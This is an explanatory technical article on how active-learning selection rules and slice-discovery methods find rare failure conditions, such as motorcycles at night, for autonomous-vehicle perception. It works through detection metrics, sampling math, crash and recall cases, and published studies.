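# Active Labelling for Rare Failure Conditions in Autonomous-Vehicle Perception

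## Why a detector that is good on average can fail in rare conditions

Active learning methods choose which unlabelled examples people should label next, so that a model improves as much as possible from a limited amount of labelling. Developers of self-driving cars can use them to pick images from their vehicles' recordings. Most of those images show ordinary traffic in good light, so a model trained on them mainly learns those conditions. Active labelling for rare failure conditions is used to find cases that are rare in the data and that the model handles badly, such as motorcycles at night or pedestrians in fog.

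### What a detector puts out, and how testers score it

A camera-based object detector takes an image, as a grid of colour values, and outputs a list of boxes. Each box has four coordinates, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Many detectors work in two stages. Faster R-CNN, a widely used design from 2015, first generates a few hundred region proposals, which are boxes that may contain an object, and then classifies each one as a type of object or as background. A last step removes duplicates and boxes with very low confidence.

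Testers compare these boxes with boxes that people drew on the same images. A predicted box is correct if it has the right class and overlaps a real object's box closely enough. A common rule is that the area the two boxes share must be at least half of the total area they cover. A real object with no correct box is a missed detection, or false negative, and a predicted box that matches no real object is a false positive. The detector may miss a motorcycle because it never proposed a region there, or because it classified the region as background. It may also place the box correctly but label it "bicycle", which counts as both a missed motorcycle and a false bicycle.

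Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, so the miss rate is one minus recall. The two pull against each other, since accepting boxes of lower confidence finds more objects and lets in more false alarms. Average precision (AP) sums up this trade-off for one class. Testers sort all the boxes for the class by confidence, go down the list, and record precision $P_k$ and recall $R_k$ after each box. Then

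$$\text{AP} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

Suppose the test images contain four motorcycles and the detector returns five boxes, which from most to least confident are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Recall rises by 0.25 at each right box, where precision is 1, 1 and 3/4. The AP is therefore 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75), or about 69%. The fourth motorcycle adds nothing because the detector missed it. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP over all classes. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the curve and in how much overlap a box needs to count as right, so AP figures from different papers are often not comparable.

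### What the average hides

A slice is a subset of the data whose examples share a condition, such as "motorcycles at night". It is rare if the labelled data contain few examples of it, and the unlabelled recordings usually contain few as well. Worst-slice performance is the model's score on the slice it handles worst. Testers measure it by scoring the model on each slice in a list and taking the lowest score, so the result leaves out any slice not on the list.

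Suppose a test set has 100,000 objects, of which 100, or 0.1%, belong to one slice. A detector misses 5% of the other objects, which is 4,995, and half of the slice, which is 50, so its overall miss rate is 5.045%. If it had missed only 5% of the slice, the overall rate would have been 5.000%. If it had missed all 100, the rate would have been 5.095%, and few people reading a results table would notice the difference. Developers trying to lower the overall rate also have slightly more to gain from a small improvement on common objects than from a large one on the slice. Cutting the miss rate on common objects from 5% to 4.95% prevents about 50 misses, while cutting it on the slice from 50% to 5% prevents 45.

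mAP corrects part of this, because a rare class counts as much as a common one. It does nothing for a rare slice inside a class. If a tenth of all motorcycles appear at night and an otherwise perfect detector loses every one of those, it still scores 90% AP on motorcycles. Over ten classes its mAP is 99%.

Training usually relies on an average too, adjusting the network to reduce its mean error over the labelled examples. A slice with 0.1% of the objects supplies about 0.1% of the terms in that mean. Large errors on rare objects can give them more weight than their numbers suggest, but the network still has only a few examples from which to learn how such objects vary.

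Real driving data are about as lopsided as the invented test set. Kothawade, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) introduced *TALISMAN*, a method for finding images that resemble a few examples of a known weakness. They found that BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving images, has roughly one motorcycle at night for every 1,060 cars (0.094%). When they trained a Faster R-CNN detector on 5% of the dataset, it scored about 55% on cars and about 9% on motorcycles.

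The 9% covers motorcycles at all hours, and Kothawade and colleagues report a wider gap for rare slices. It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from scarcity. Motorcycles are smaller than cars, and darkness reduces contrast, so some gap would probably remain even with equal numbers of training examples. The detector was also trained on only a small dataset, and its 2021 scores don't show what a commercial fleet achieves now.

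### Tempe, 2018

*TALISMAN* cites a fatal crash to support its case. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to a footnote in the paper, the car "did not detect a pedestrian on a highway at night".

The car's data contradict this. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used those data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

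| Seconds before impact | Sensor and classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar: vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Lidar (laser ranging): other | Static |
| 4.2 | Lidar: vehicle | Static, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar: vehicle and other, alternating | Alternately static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Lidar: bicycle | Static, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Lidar: other | Static, partly in the car's way |
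| 1.2 | Lidar: bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each change of class made it harder for the software to predict where an object would go, because the prediction relied partly on the object's past positions and the software discarded these whenever the class changed. It therefore kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane. By the time the system placed her in the car's path, impact was 1.2 seconds away. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to guard against false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

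The footnote is correct in a narrow sense, because the scoring rules for detectors count a pedestrian labelled "vehicle" as a missed pedestrian. But the NTSB timeline attributes the classifications to radar and lidar, and none to the cameras, so the crash is poor evidence about what a camera-based detector misses in the dark. More labelled examples of people pushing bicycles might have made the classification more stable, but they would not have changed the one-second delay or the rule, which Uber later rewrote, that discarded the tracking history. The agency named the human operator, who was looking at her phone instead of the road, as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk-assessment procedures among the contributing factors.

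### Errors of perception and errors of behaviour

A more recent case that fits the problem better occurred on June 20, 2026, when an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving subsidiary, encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. The road had not been closed off with cones. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then backed out under remote guidance. Zoox recalled all 105 vehicles running the software. In its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, the company wrote that the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026)). Zoox had found no other event of this kind and no injuries. But a week before the recall, NHTSA's top official had spoken of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and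 other first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

Zoox left the cause field in its filing blank, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a lack of labelled smoke was to blame. The case also differs slightly from motorcycles at night, because smoke is itself a hazard as well as something that hides other objects. A detector with no class for smoke would lose no benchmark points for failing to detect it.

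Other failures in rare conditions occur even though the car detects the hazard. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on. In an earlier recall, Waymo cars stopped or began to stop for school buses with flashing red lights, then set off too early because the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo traced this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) to a change in how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Labelling thousands more images of floods and school buses would not have fixed either fault.

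Some failures are hard to assign to a single cause. Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in April and May 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company explained that the software gave priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The June software update addressed both, but Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven further incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 9. Waymo then took its cars off freeways and recalled 4,488 of them.

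None of these fleets drives by camera alone. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras are not enough, partly because radar works through rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view. On a car with several types of sensor, another sensor may detect what the camera misses. Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, relies on cameras, and NHTSA is investigating whether it fails to detect that poor visibility has degraded its view and to warn the driver. The agency opened the investigation in October 2024 and has since upgraded it to an engineering analysis. It has nine crashes on file, one of them fatal, and has not ordered a recall over this issue.

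### The labelling loop

When perception is at fault, the obvious fix is to label more images of the condition, but there are too many images to label them all. Waymo reports driving millions of road miles a week. At an average of 25 mph, one million miles takes 40,000 hours, and one camera saving one frame a second would produce 144 million images in that time, compared with 100,000 in all of BDD100K. People have to draw a box around every relevant object in each image they label, and if the condition appears in 0.1% of images or fewer, almost all of that work would go into labelling more cars in daylight. Software can draft the boxes, but a detector that misses motorcycles at night will also leave them out of its drafts.

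Active learning replaces the single large labelling job with a loop:

1. Engineers train the detector on the labelled set, the images that people have annotated so far.
2. They run it over the unlabelled pool, the recorded images still waiting, and compute scores from its outputs.
3. An acquisition function, a rule that turns those scores into a choice, selects a batch no larger than the labelling budget for the round.
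4. People label the batch, and the images move from the pool to the labelled set.
5. The engineers retrain the detector and start again.

Researchers usually simulate active labelling on a public dataset that is already labelled. They hide most of the labels and reveal them only for the images that the selection rule, called the acquisition function, picks. For motorcycles at night, Kothawade and colleagues began with 363 labelled images and retrained the detector from scratch in every round. Different methods can share everything in the loop except the acquisition function, so comparing methods mostly means comparing these functions. The most common one, uncertainty sampling, picks the images the detector is least sure about.

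Other rules depend on what an image resembles, which they measure using embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a network represents an image, or a region of it, partway through its computation. ResNet-50, a common network, produces 2,048 numbers for a whole image. The individual numbers may mean nothing to a person, but training tends to give similar lists to inputs that the network treats alike, so the embeddings of two motorcycles should be closer together than those of a motorcycle and a bus. Developers can therefore search the unlabelled pool for images like a given example. In the embedding of a whole street scene, road, buildings and sky can swamp a distant motorcycle because they fill most of the picture, whereas the embedding of a single region proposal describes mainly what is inside that box. Both kinds of embedding come from a network that has seen few examples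 of the rare slice, so it may not yet distinguish a motorcycle at night from the dark around it.

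## Why the usual selection rules miss rare slices

The simplest acquisition function is random choice, which gives every image in the unlabelled pool the same chance. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 images in a pool show motorcycles at night, and the labelling budget is 1,000. The expected number of these images in the batch is 1,000 × 100/100,000, or one. Each of the 100 has a 1% chance of entering the batch, so the chance that none of them does is about 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%. To collect ten, people would have to label about 10,000 images. Random choice does, on average, sample every slice in proportion to its size, whatever the detector currently gets wrong, while some more complex rules select rare slices even less often.

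### Rules based on uncertainty

Uncertainty sampling starts from the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ that a model gives to the $K$ possible classes. It has three common versions:

- Entropy picks the examples with the highest $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally.
- Least confidence picks the examples whose top probability, $\max_i p_i$, is lowest.
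- Margin picks the examples with the smallest gap between the two highest probabilities.

Margin, entropy and least-confidence sampling can disagree. Suppose a detector gives one box 0.50 for bicycle, 0.45 for motorcycle and 0.05 for background, and gives another box 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Margin sampling ranks the first box higher, while the other two rules rank the second higher. But all three can miss a rare slice when the detector is confidently wrong. They may select a motorcycle at night if the detector is uncertain about it, but one that the detector scores as 99% background goes to the bottom of all three rankings.

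Detectors add a complication, because they make hundreds of predictions per image and people label whole images. Something has to turn all those predictions into one number. For the entropy baseline in *TALISMAN*, Kothawade and colleagues treated each class as a yes-or-no question, took the highest entropy over the classes for each region proposal, and averaged the result over 300 proposals:

$$s = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{r=1}^{300}\max_{c} H(p_{r,c}), \qquad H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

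For example, a night image might have 300 proposals, one of which covers a motorcycle that the detector scores at 0.5, the most uncertain value possible. That proposal has an entropy of 1 bit. The other 299 cover road and sky, where the highest class probability is 0.01 and the entropy is 0.081 bits each. The image's mean entropy is 0.084 bits, compared with 0.081 for the same street without the motorcycle. A daytime image might have 30 cars among its 300 proposals, each recognised with a probability of 0.9 and so an entropy of 0.47 bits. Its mean is 0.120 bits, which ranks it well above the motorcycle image, although the detector recognises every car correctly. In practice several proposals usually cover one object, so the motorcycle would raise its image's score by more than this, but each car would also raise the daytime score by more.

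Taking the maximum over the image avoids the dilution, but one odd box can then decide the score. *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues, 2020) compared the two options at NVIDIA, starting from 100,000 labelled driving images and selecting 200,000 more. Averaged entropy reached 73.53 on a version of mAP averaged over object sizes, barely above the 73.36 of random selection, and produced 84% more boxes. Maximum entropy reached 75.21 with 43% more boxes. (The paper's text names the average as the better form of entropy, but its results table shows the opposite.) These are overall scores on five broad classes, so they don't show whether either option helped a rare slice.

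The printed formula for the least-confidence baseline in *TALISMAN* averages each proposal's smallest class probability, whereas the usual definition uses the largest. If the code follows this formula, the baseline does not measure uncertainty in the usual sense.

### Rules based on variety

As Haussmann and colleagues point out, ranking by uncertainty alone also tends to fill a batch with nearly identical frames, because consecutive frames of a recording get similar scores. A detector probably learns little more from ten frames of the same parked motorcycle than from one.

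Core-set selection ignores uncertainty altogether and aims for coverage. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed choosing a batch $A$ of at most $B$ images so that no image in the dataset lies far from a labelled one. With $L$ as the labelled set and $d$ as the distance between two embeddings, the goal is

$$\min_{A:\,|A|\le B}\;\max_{i}\;\min_{j\in A\cup L} d(x_i,x_j)$$

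This is the k-centre problem. Solving it exactly takes too much computation, so a greedy procedure repeatedly adds the image farthest from its nearest labelled or already chosen neighbour.

How well core-set selection suits rare slices depends on whether the embedding places their images far from the rest. Kothawade and colleagues used whole-image embeddings for their core-set baseline, so a distant motorcycle may affect the embedding less than a raindrop on the lens. If motorcycles at night form a tight group, labelling one leaves all the others close to a labelled image, and the procedure selects images elsewhere. Sener and Savarese's mathematical guarantee also concerns the average loss over the dataset, which a rare slice barely affects.

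BADGE combines variety with uncertainty. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, reasoned that an example is worth labelling if its label would change the network a lot. The size of that change depends on the gradient, the direction and amount by which training would adjust the weights. Computing it requires the label, which nobody has yet, so BADGE pretends that the model's own top guess $\hat y$ is correct. For the last layer, the part of the gradient that belongs to class $i$ is

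$$(g_x)_i = \big(p_i - \mathbb{1}[i=\hat y]\big)\,z(x)$$

where $z(x)$ is the example's embedding and the bracket is 1 for the guessed class and 0 for the others. BADGE then builds the batch with k-means++, a procedure that draws examples one at a time, with a probability proportional to the squared distance from the nearest example already drawn. Long gradients that point in different directions have the best chance.

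The gradient is short when the model is confident. With two classes at 0.5 each, its length is 0.71 times that of $z(x)$. With background at 0.99 and motorcycle at 0.01, it is only 0.014 times, a difference of a factor of 2,500 in squared length. All the confident examples sit close together near zero, so once the batch contains one of them, the others have almost no chance of being selected, however different their embeddings are. Ash and colleagues prove that the predicted label, which BADGE treats as true, gives the shortest gradient of any label, so BADGE never overstates an example's value but can greatly understate it. If an example scored as 99% background turns out to be a motorcycle, the true gradient is 99 times as long as the one BADGE used.

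### The missed-cluster effect

A model can be confidently wrong about a whole group of examples because its first labelled set contained none of them. This is known as the missed-cluster effect. Schütze and colleagues first recognised it in text classification in 2006, according to *DEUCE* (2025), a paper on active learning that starts without labels.

*Two faces of active learning* (Dasgupta, 2011) gives an example with four groups of points along a line. From left to right, the groups hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data. The first group is negative, the second is positive, the third is negative in its left half and positive in its right half, and the fourth is positive. The model can only choose a threshold, and it classifies everything to the left of that threshold as negative and everything to the right as positive.

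A small first sample may well come from the large groups alone. With ten random points, the chance of that is about 35%. The threshold then lands between the large groups, inside the right small group. Uncertainty sampling selects the point closest to the threshold, so this point and every later one come from that small group. The model learns to split this group perfectly but misclassifies all of the other small group, an error of 5%. A threshold further left would have an error of 2.5%. Even unlimited labels would not correct this, because the rule never selects a point from the misclassified group. *Dirichlet Active Learning* (2023) contains a similar case, in which margin sampling fails to find the boundary between a large cluster and a small one.

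One remedy from theory is an algorithm that keeps every threshold still plausible given the labels so far and requests a label wherever those thresholds disagree. In Dasgupta's example, they disagree about both small groups, so the algorithm misses neither. As Ash and colleagues note, neural networks are too flexible for this method. Some plausible network disagrees about almost every example, so the algorithm requests almost all the labels.

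### A test with groups left out on purpose

Attenberg and Provost observed the effect inside a rare class in 2011 and warned that it does not show in overall scores. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) tested whether it persists in modern pretrained networks. The study used text and was designed to measure what each selection rule missed.

In one task, the classifier had to find hate speech directed at religious groups, which made up 1.34% of the training comments. Of the first 100 labelled comments, 50 were hate speech, all of it against Muslims. The pool also contained comments attacking Jews, Christians and other groups. Each rule then selected 100 comments a round for ten rounds, and the researchers repeated the experiment 25 times. The other task used news articles, and its first labels included world news but no sport. Recall on the omitted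 groups shows whether a rule made up for their absence from the first labels.

| Rule | News: recall on omitted group | Hate speech: recall on omitted groups | Hate speech: recall on included group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56% | 17% | 49% |
| Least confidence | 90% | 2% | 10% |
| Core-set | 90% | 16% | 30% |
| BADGE | 91% | 10% | 22% |
| Discriminative active learning | 91% | 55% | 53% |

On news, every rule easily beat random choice. On hate speech, only discriminative active learning did. Least confidence and BADGE did worse than random choice, and core-set did about as well. Discriminative active learning trains a second network to tell labelled documents from unlabelled ones, and selects those that this network most confidently classes as unlabelled. Like core-set, it uses the classifier's embeddings but not its probabilities, and Silcock and Löwe cannot explain why only one of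 the two worked. Precision on hate speech stayed below 0.2 for every rule, so more than 80% of the documents flagged as hate speech were false alarms.

Silcock and Löwe blame the missed-cluster effect for least confidence's poor result, but their counts only partly fit that explanation. Least confidence selected 69 hateful comments, including about 27 from the omitted groups, compared with an average of about eight expected from random choice. The classifier still recognised fewer comments from those groups afterwards. It also became much worse at recognising attacks on Muslims, which were in its training data from the start. Training on borderline comments seems to have harmed the classifier more generally.

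The percentages do not transfer to driving images, but the mechanism could, since it requires only that the selection rule rely on probabilities from a model whose first labels omit a group. The problem may be worse with images, because a document has one label while an image has dozens of objects that dilute its score, and because motorcycles at night can be ten times rarer than the hate speech was. Silcock and Löwe suspect that the gap persisted on hate speech because the classifier was poor initially. If they are right, the gap could also persist for a detector as weak as the one in *TALISMAN*, which scored 9% AP on motorcycles.

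### Where uncertainty does find rare cases

Uncertainty sampling often helps when imbalance is moderate, because a model tends to be unsure about classes with few labels and so selects more examples from them. It can also work when positives are extremely rare. Mussmann, Jia and Liang studied pairs of texts in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) and found that uncertainty sampling far outperformed a fixed choice of training data. They add that the search has to cover the whole pool when positives are this rare. Engineers sometimes save computation by scoring only a small random part of the pool, which is enough when classes are balanced, but with very rare positives that part will probably contain no uncertain examples.

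Pretraining can also help. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) found that pretrained models needed up to five times fewer labels with uncertainty sampling, while models trained from scratch gained nothing or got worse. With the pretrained models, uncertainty sampling selected rare product categories and objects against unusual backgrounds, probably because pretraining had already separated such examples in the embedding. A motorcycle in the dark is similar to an object against an unusual background. But Silcock and Löwe's classifier was also pretrained, so pretraining doesn't guarantee this benefit.

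The most relevant evidence from driving comes from a Waymo paper, *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022). Jiang, Najibi and colleagues trained five copies of a lidar detector from different starting points and measured how much the copies' scores varied for each object. High variance picked out both rare objects, which more labels would help with, and hard ones, such as a car almost hidden behind a truck, which stay ambiguous however many labels there are. Keeping only objects less than 50 metres away with more than 200 laser points removed many of the hard ones and left a much higher concentration of rare ones.

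A camera has no laser points to count. Filtering by the nearest substitutes, such as the size and brightness of a bounding box, could remove the slice that engineers want, for example motorcycles at night, which are both rare and hard.

### Repairing the uncertainty signal

Some recent work reweights uncertainty in favour of rare classes. *Streamlining the Development of Active Learning Methods in Real-World Object Detection* (2025) gives a prediction's uncertainty more weight the less often the detector predicts that class in the unlabelled pool, and includes tests on BDD100K. *Portable Active Learning for Object Detection* (2026) combines uncertainty for each class with a class-weighted entropy for the image, a bonus for variety among rare classes and a penalty for similar images. It needs only the detector's outputs, and it beat earlier methods on BDD100K and two general image datasets.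 Both methods assign weight by class, so they may select more motorcycles without favouring those at night, and neither can give weight to an object that the detector has not predicted.

*Generative Verification* (Zhang and Gong, 2026) targets confident mistakes by using a second network to check the detector's labels. The method crops up to three of the detector's most confident boxes in each image. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, then labels each crop ten times, starting from random noise each time and without access to the detector's confidence. Boxes for which none of the ten labels matches the detector's rank highest, ordered by the detector's confidence. Boxes with some matches come next, and those with ten matches come last. An image's score is the sum of its boxes' scores. A motorcycle that the detector labels a bicycle with 95% confidence could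 therefore become a priority, although selection by entropy would miss it.

On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the detector reached 30.3% mAP after the first round of selection and 31.5% after the second, about one point higher than with the best competing method in both rounds. Most of that lead remained when the network produced one label per crop instead of ten. On a smaller dataset, the lead shrank to 0.02 points by the second round. Zhang and Gong have not yet tested whether an ordinary classifier could do the checking as well.

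Zhang and Gong did not test their method on driving images or on slices. The diffusion model's check is only partly independent of the detector, because the model is trained on crops from the same labelled set. If that set has no motorcycles at night, the diffusion model has not been trained on any either, although the encoder that prepares the crops has been trained on millions of other photographs. The method also scores only the boxes that the detector outputs. When the detector mistakes a motorcycle for background, there is no crop to check, so Zhang and Gong suggest adding a separate term for images in which the detector probably misses objects.

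## How a slice is defined and found

The selection rules described so far work without knowing which condition the detector fails on. A developer who already suspects that it fails on motorcycles at night can search for those images directly, but needs a rule that defines which images belong to the slice. The developer can use this rule to measure how badly the detector does on labelled test images in the slice, and to find more images to label in the unlabelled pool. Developers can build the rule from recorded metadata, example images, a text description or the model's own errors.

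### Recorded metadata

A recording usually includes a time and a position, which engineers can use to look up the light, the weather and the type of road. Filtering by these takes almost no effort, and the result is easy to understand.

But metadata describe the scene, not the objects in it. In the earlier pool of 100,000 images, 100 show motorcycles at night. If 30,000 of the pool's images come from night drives, a random 1,000 of those would contain 3.3 of the wanted images on average, compared with one in a random 1,000 from the whole pool. To narrow the search to motorcycles, engineers need either labels, which the pool lacks, or the detector's predictions, which are least reliable on this slice.

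Simple image statistics can sometimes replace missing metadata. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, used them to tag 1,000 driving frames. Low brightness and a high share of dark pixels indicated night, and a lack of sharp edges indicated blur. A language model had suggested which conditions to look for, and Hüger dropped pedestrians at crossings because no simple signal could identify them reliably. Only two frames were tagged as night and three as glare.

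Hüger then weighted each condition by risk and picked the 200 highest-scoring frames for testing. Of these, 98.5% showed a missed pedestrian in a risky condition, compared with 34% of 200 random frames. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because a frame could count only if it belonged to a risk slice, and 634 of the 1,000 frames belonged to none. The small detector also missed about 95% of pedestrians in the random frames and 87% in the selected ones, so it would have failed on almost any frame with people in it. The pool had only two night frames, and both were selected.

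Metadata also miss conditions that nobody thought to record. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, notes that failures do not always correspond to developers' metadata. In driving data, the weather may be recorded as "clear" while the road is still wet and reflects headlights.

### 600 slices, most of them nearly empty

Combining attributes makes slices more specific but quickly reduces the number of objects in each. With 10 object classes, 4 kinds of weather, 3 light levels and 5 road types, there are 10 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 600 slices. A test set of 100,000 labelled objects has an average of 167 per slice, but the objects are spread very unevenly.

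Suppose that 55% of 100,000 labelled objects are cars, 80% of the objects appear in clear weather, 60% in daylight and 60% on city streets, and that these shares are independent. The expected number of cars in clear daylight on city streets is then 100,000 × 0.55 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 15,840. If 0.5% of the objects are motorcycles, 30% appear at night, 1% in fog and 12% on residential streets, the expected number of motorcycles on foggy residential streets at night is 0.18. Testers would need about 56 million labelled objects to expect 100 such motorcycles.

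Small slices also produce false alarms. If each of the 600 slices had ten objects and the detector missed 5% of objects everywhere, about seven slices would still show a miss rate of 30% or more by chance. A developer might then label more data for those seven slices, even though the detector is no worse on them than on the others.

Leaving some attributes open gives larger slices, such as motorcycles at night in any weather and on any road. It also increases the number of slices, because each attribute gains the option "any". The count becomes 11 × 5 × 4 × 6, minus the one case where every attribute is open, or 1,319 overlapping slices. Adding a fifth attribute with three values, such as how much of the object is hidden, raises the count to 5,279.

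*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) searches such combinations by starting with single tags and adding one at a time. Adding a tag can never make a slice larger, so once a slice has fewer than ten images, the search drops it and every narrower version. This and other shortcuts made the search 510 times faster than checking each combination. The search cannot use the same shortcut on the model's score, because the model may do better or worse on a narrower slice. Because of the ten-image minimum, a rare condition with only nine test images never reaches the list, however badly the model does on it.

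### Example images

A handful of confirmed example images, called a query set, can define a slice without any tags. *TALISMAN* uses this method. The only other thing developers need is an embedding that puts similar cases close together.

When a slice is defined by examples, it is unclear which of their shared features matters. If all three example images of motorcycles at night also show wet roads, the search may return images of wet roads. More varied examples would help, but there may be none to add if the slice is rare. Examples also have to come from failures that somebody has already noticed.

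### Text descriptions

Developers can use a text description to search for a condition they have no picture of. The usual tool is CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned images so that an image and a fitting description get similar embeddings. A developer can type "a motorcycle at night" and rank the images in the pool by their similarity to the phrase, though the ranking is only as good as CLIP's matching of text to images.

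Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, used CLIP to produce the missing metadata. They cropped pedestrians out of three public datasets, including BDD100K, and had CLIP tag each crop for attributes such as age and clothing colour. They checked 60 crops per attribute to estimate how often the tags were right. On BDD100K, 81% of the pedestrians tagged as wearing bright clothes were wearing them, but CLIP found only 30% of all the pedestrians in bright clothes.

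Wrong tags make a weak slice look healthier, because they mix in ordinary cases. Write $C$ for "has the tag" and $S$ for "really belongs to the slice", and let $p_C$ and $p_{\neg C}$ be the shares of tagged and untagged examples that CLIP sorted correctly. If the detector's errors are independent of CLIP's, the true error rate in the slice is

$$p(e\mid S)=\frac{p(e\mid C)\,p_{\neg C}-p(e\mid \neg C)\,(1-p_C)}{p_C+p_{\neg C}-1}$$

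Suppose the detector misses 20% of tagged pedestrians and 6% of untagged ones, with $p_C$ = 0.7 and $p_{\neg C}$ = 0.95. The true miss rate for the slice is then (0.19 − 0.018)/0.65, or 26%. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the independence assumption does not always hold. Darkness, for instance, could plausibly cause both networks to make errors on the same pedestrian.

On BDD100K, a Faster R-CNN detector missed about 6% of pedestrians overall and 22% in the worst of the five top-ranked slices. That slice held 14% of the pedestrians, so it was not rare. Hidden body parts, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the slice descriptions. The ranking depends on slice size as well as error, and the researchers had removed small pedestrians because CLIP could not tag them well. The search also covers only attributes listed beforehand.

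Single tags poorly describe conditions that involve a relation between objects. For example, the tags "bicycle" and "hidden" do not show that a person is partly hiding the bicycle. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write full descriptions, such as "bicycle partly hidden by a person". A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then estimated how well each object fitted each description. The researchers kept a description only if the detector's errors rose as the fit improved. "Very distant cars" failed this test, and too few objects matched "cars occluded severely by trees" for a conclusive result.

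Of the 102 descriptions, 74% corresponded to a failure that experts had identified, and together they covered 90% of those failures. *HiBug2* produced 3,666 tag combinations, of which 36% corresponded to an expert-identified failure, and together they covered 71% of those failures. The test was easier than real use because Zhang, Wang and colleagues had replaced every prediction outside the experts' slices with the correct answer, so no other errors could interfere with the search. In a separate experiment, they gave labelled images that matched the bicycle description more weight in training. AP on bicycles reached 33.6%, compared with 28.6% when the same detector was trained further on all bicycle images with equal weight.

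### Hidden stratification

A label can hide a subgroup on which the model fails. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Their best-known example is a network that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. It scored 0.87 overall, measured as the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

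A radiologist reviewing the errors noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube used to treat a collapsed lung. In the test set, 80% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain. The network scored 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on those without, which suggests that it had partly learned to detect the treatment. It most often missed untreated patients, for whom the condition can be fatal.

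A similar split could exist within the "motorcycle" class of a driving dataset, for example if nearly every labelled motorcycle has a rider and the detector relies on the rider. Metadata on weather and time would not reveal it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for such subgroups: having experts list and label them in advance, having a person study the errors, or grouping the images automatically. A basic clustering algorithm partly separated the cases with drains, which made up 17% of its high-error group and 84% of its low-error group. On bone X-rays, it barely separated the known subgroups.

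### Automatic discovery with Domino

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) turned this kind of clustering into a method that also names the slices it finds. The method takes a trained classifier and a labelled validation set (data held back from training) and works in three steps.

1. **Embed.** CLIP or a similar network converts every validation image into an embedding $z_i$ that can be compared with text.
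2. **Cluster.** Domino groups the images by embedding, true label $y_i$ and predicted label $\hat y_i$ together. It looks for the clusters $S_1, S_2, \dots$ that make the data most probable, by maximising

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

3. **Describe.** It averages the embeddings in a cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase whose text embedding best matches the difference.

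The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much the labels and predictions count in the clustering. At zero, Domino groups images that look alike, whether or not the model gets them right. At a high value, it groups images with the same kind of error, even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose a classifier decides whether an image contains a motorcycle. One cluster might hold dark images whose label is "yes" and whose prediction is "no". Subtracting the average motorcycle image from the cluster's average leaves roughly what is unusual about the cluster, and the phrase nearest to that difference might be "at night".

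Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with known weak slices from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino identified the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the photograph cases built around a rare slice, the phrase Domino ranked first named the slice correctly about 35% of the time. These rare slices made up 1% to 10% of their class, so the tests did not cover anything rarer.

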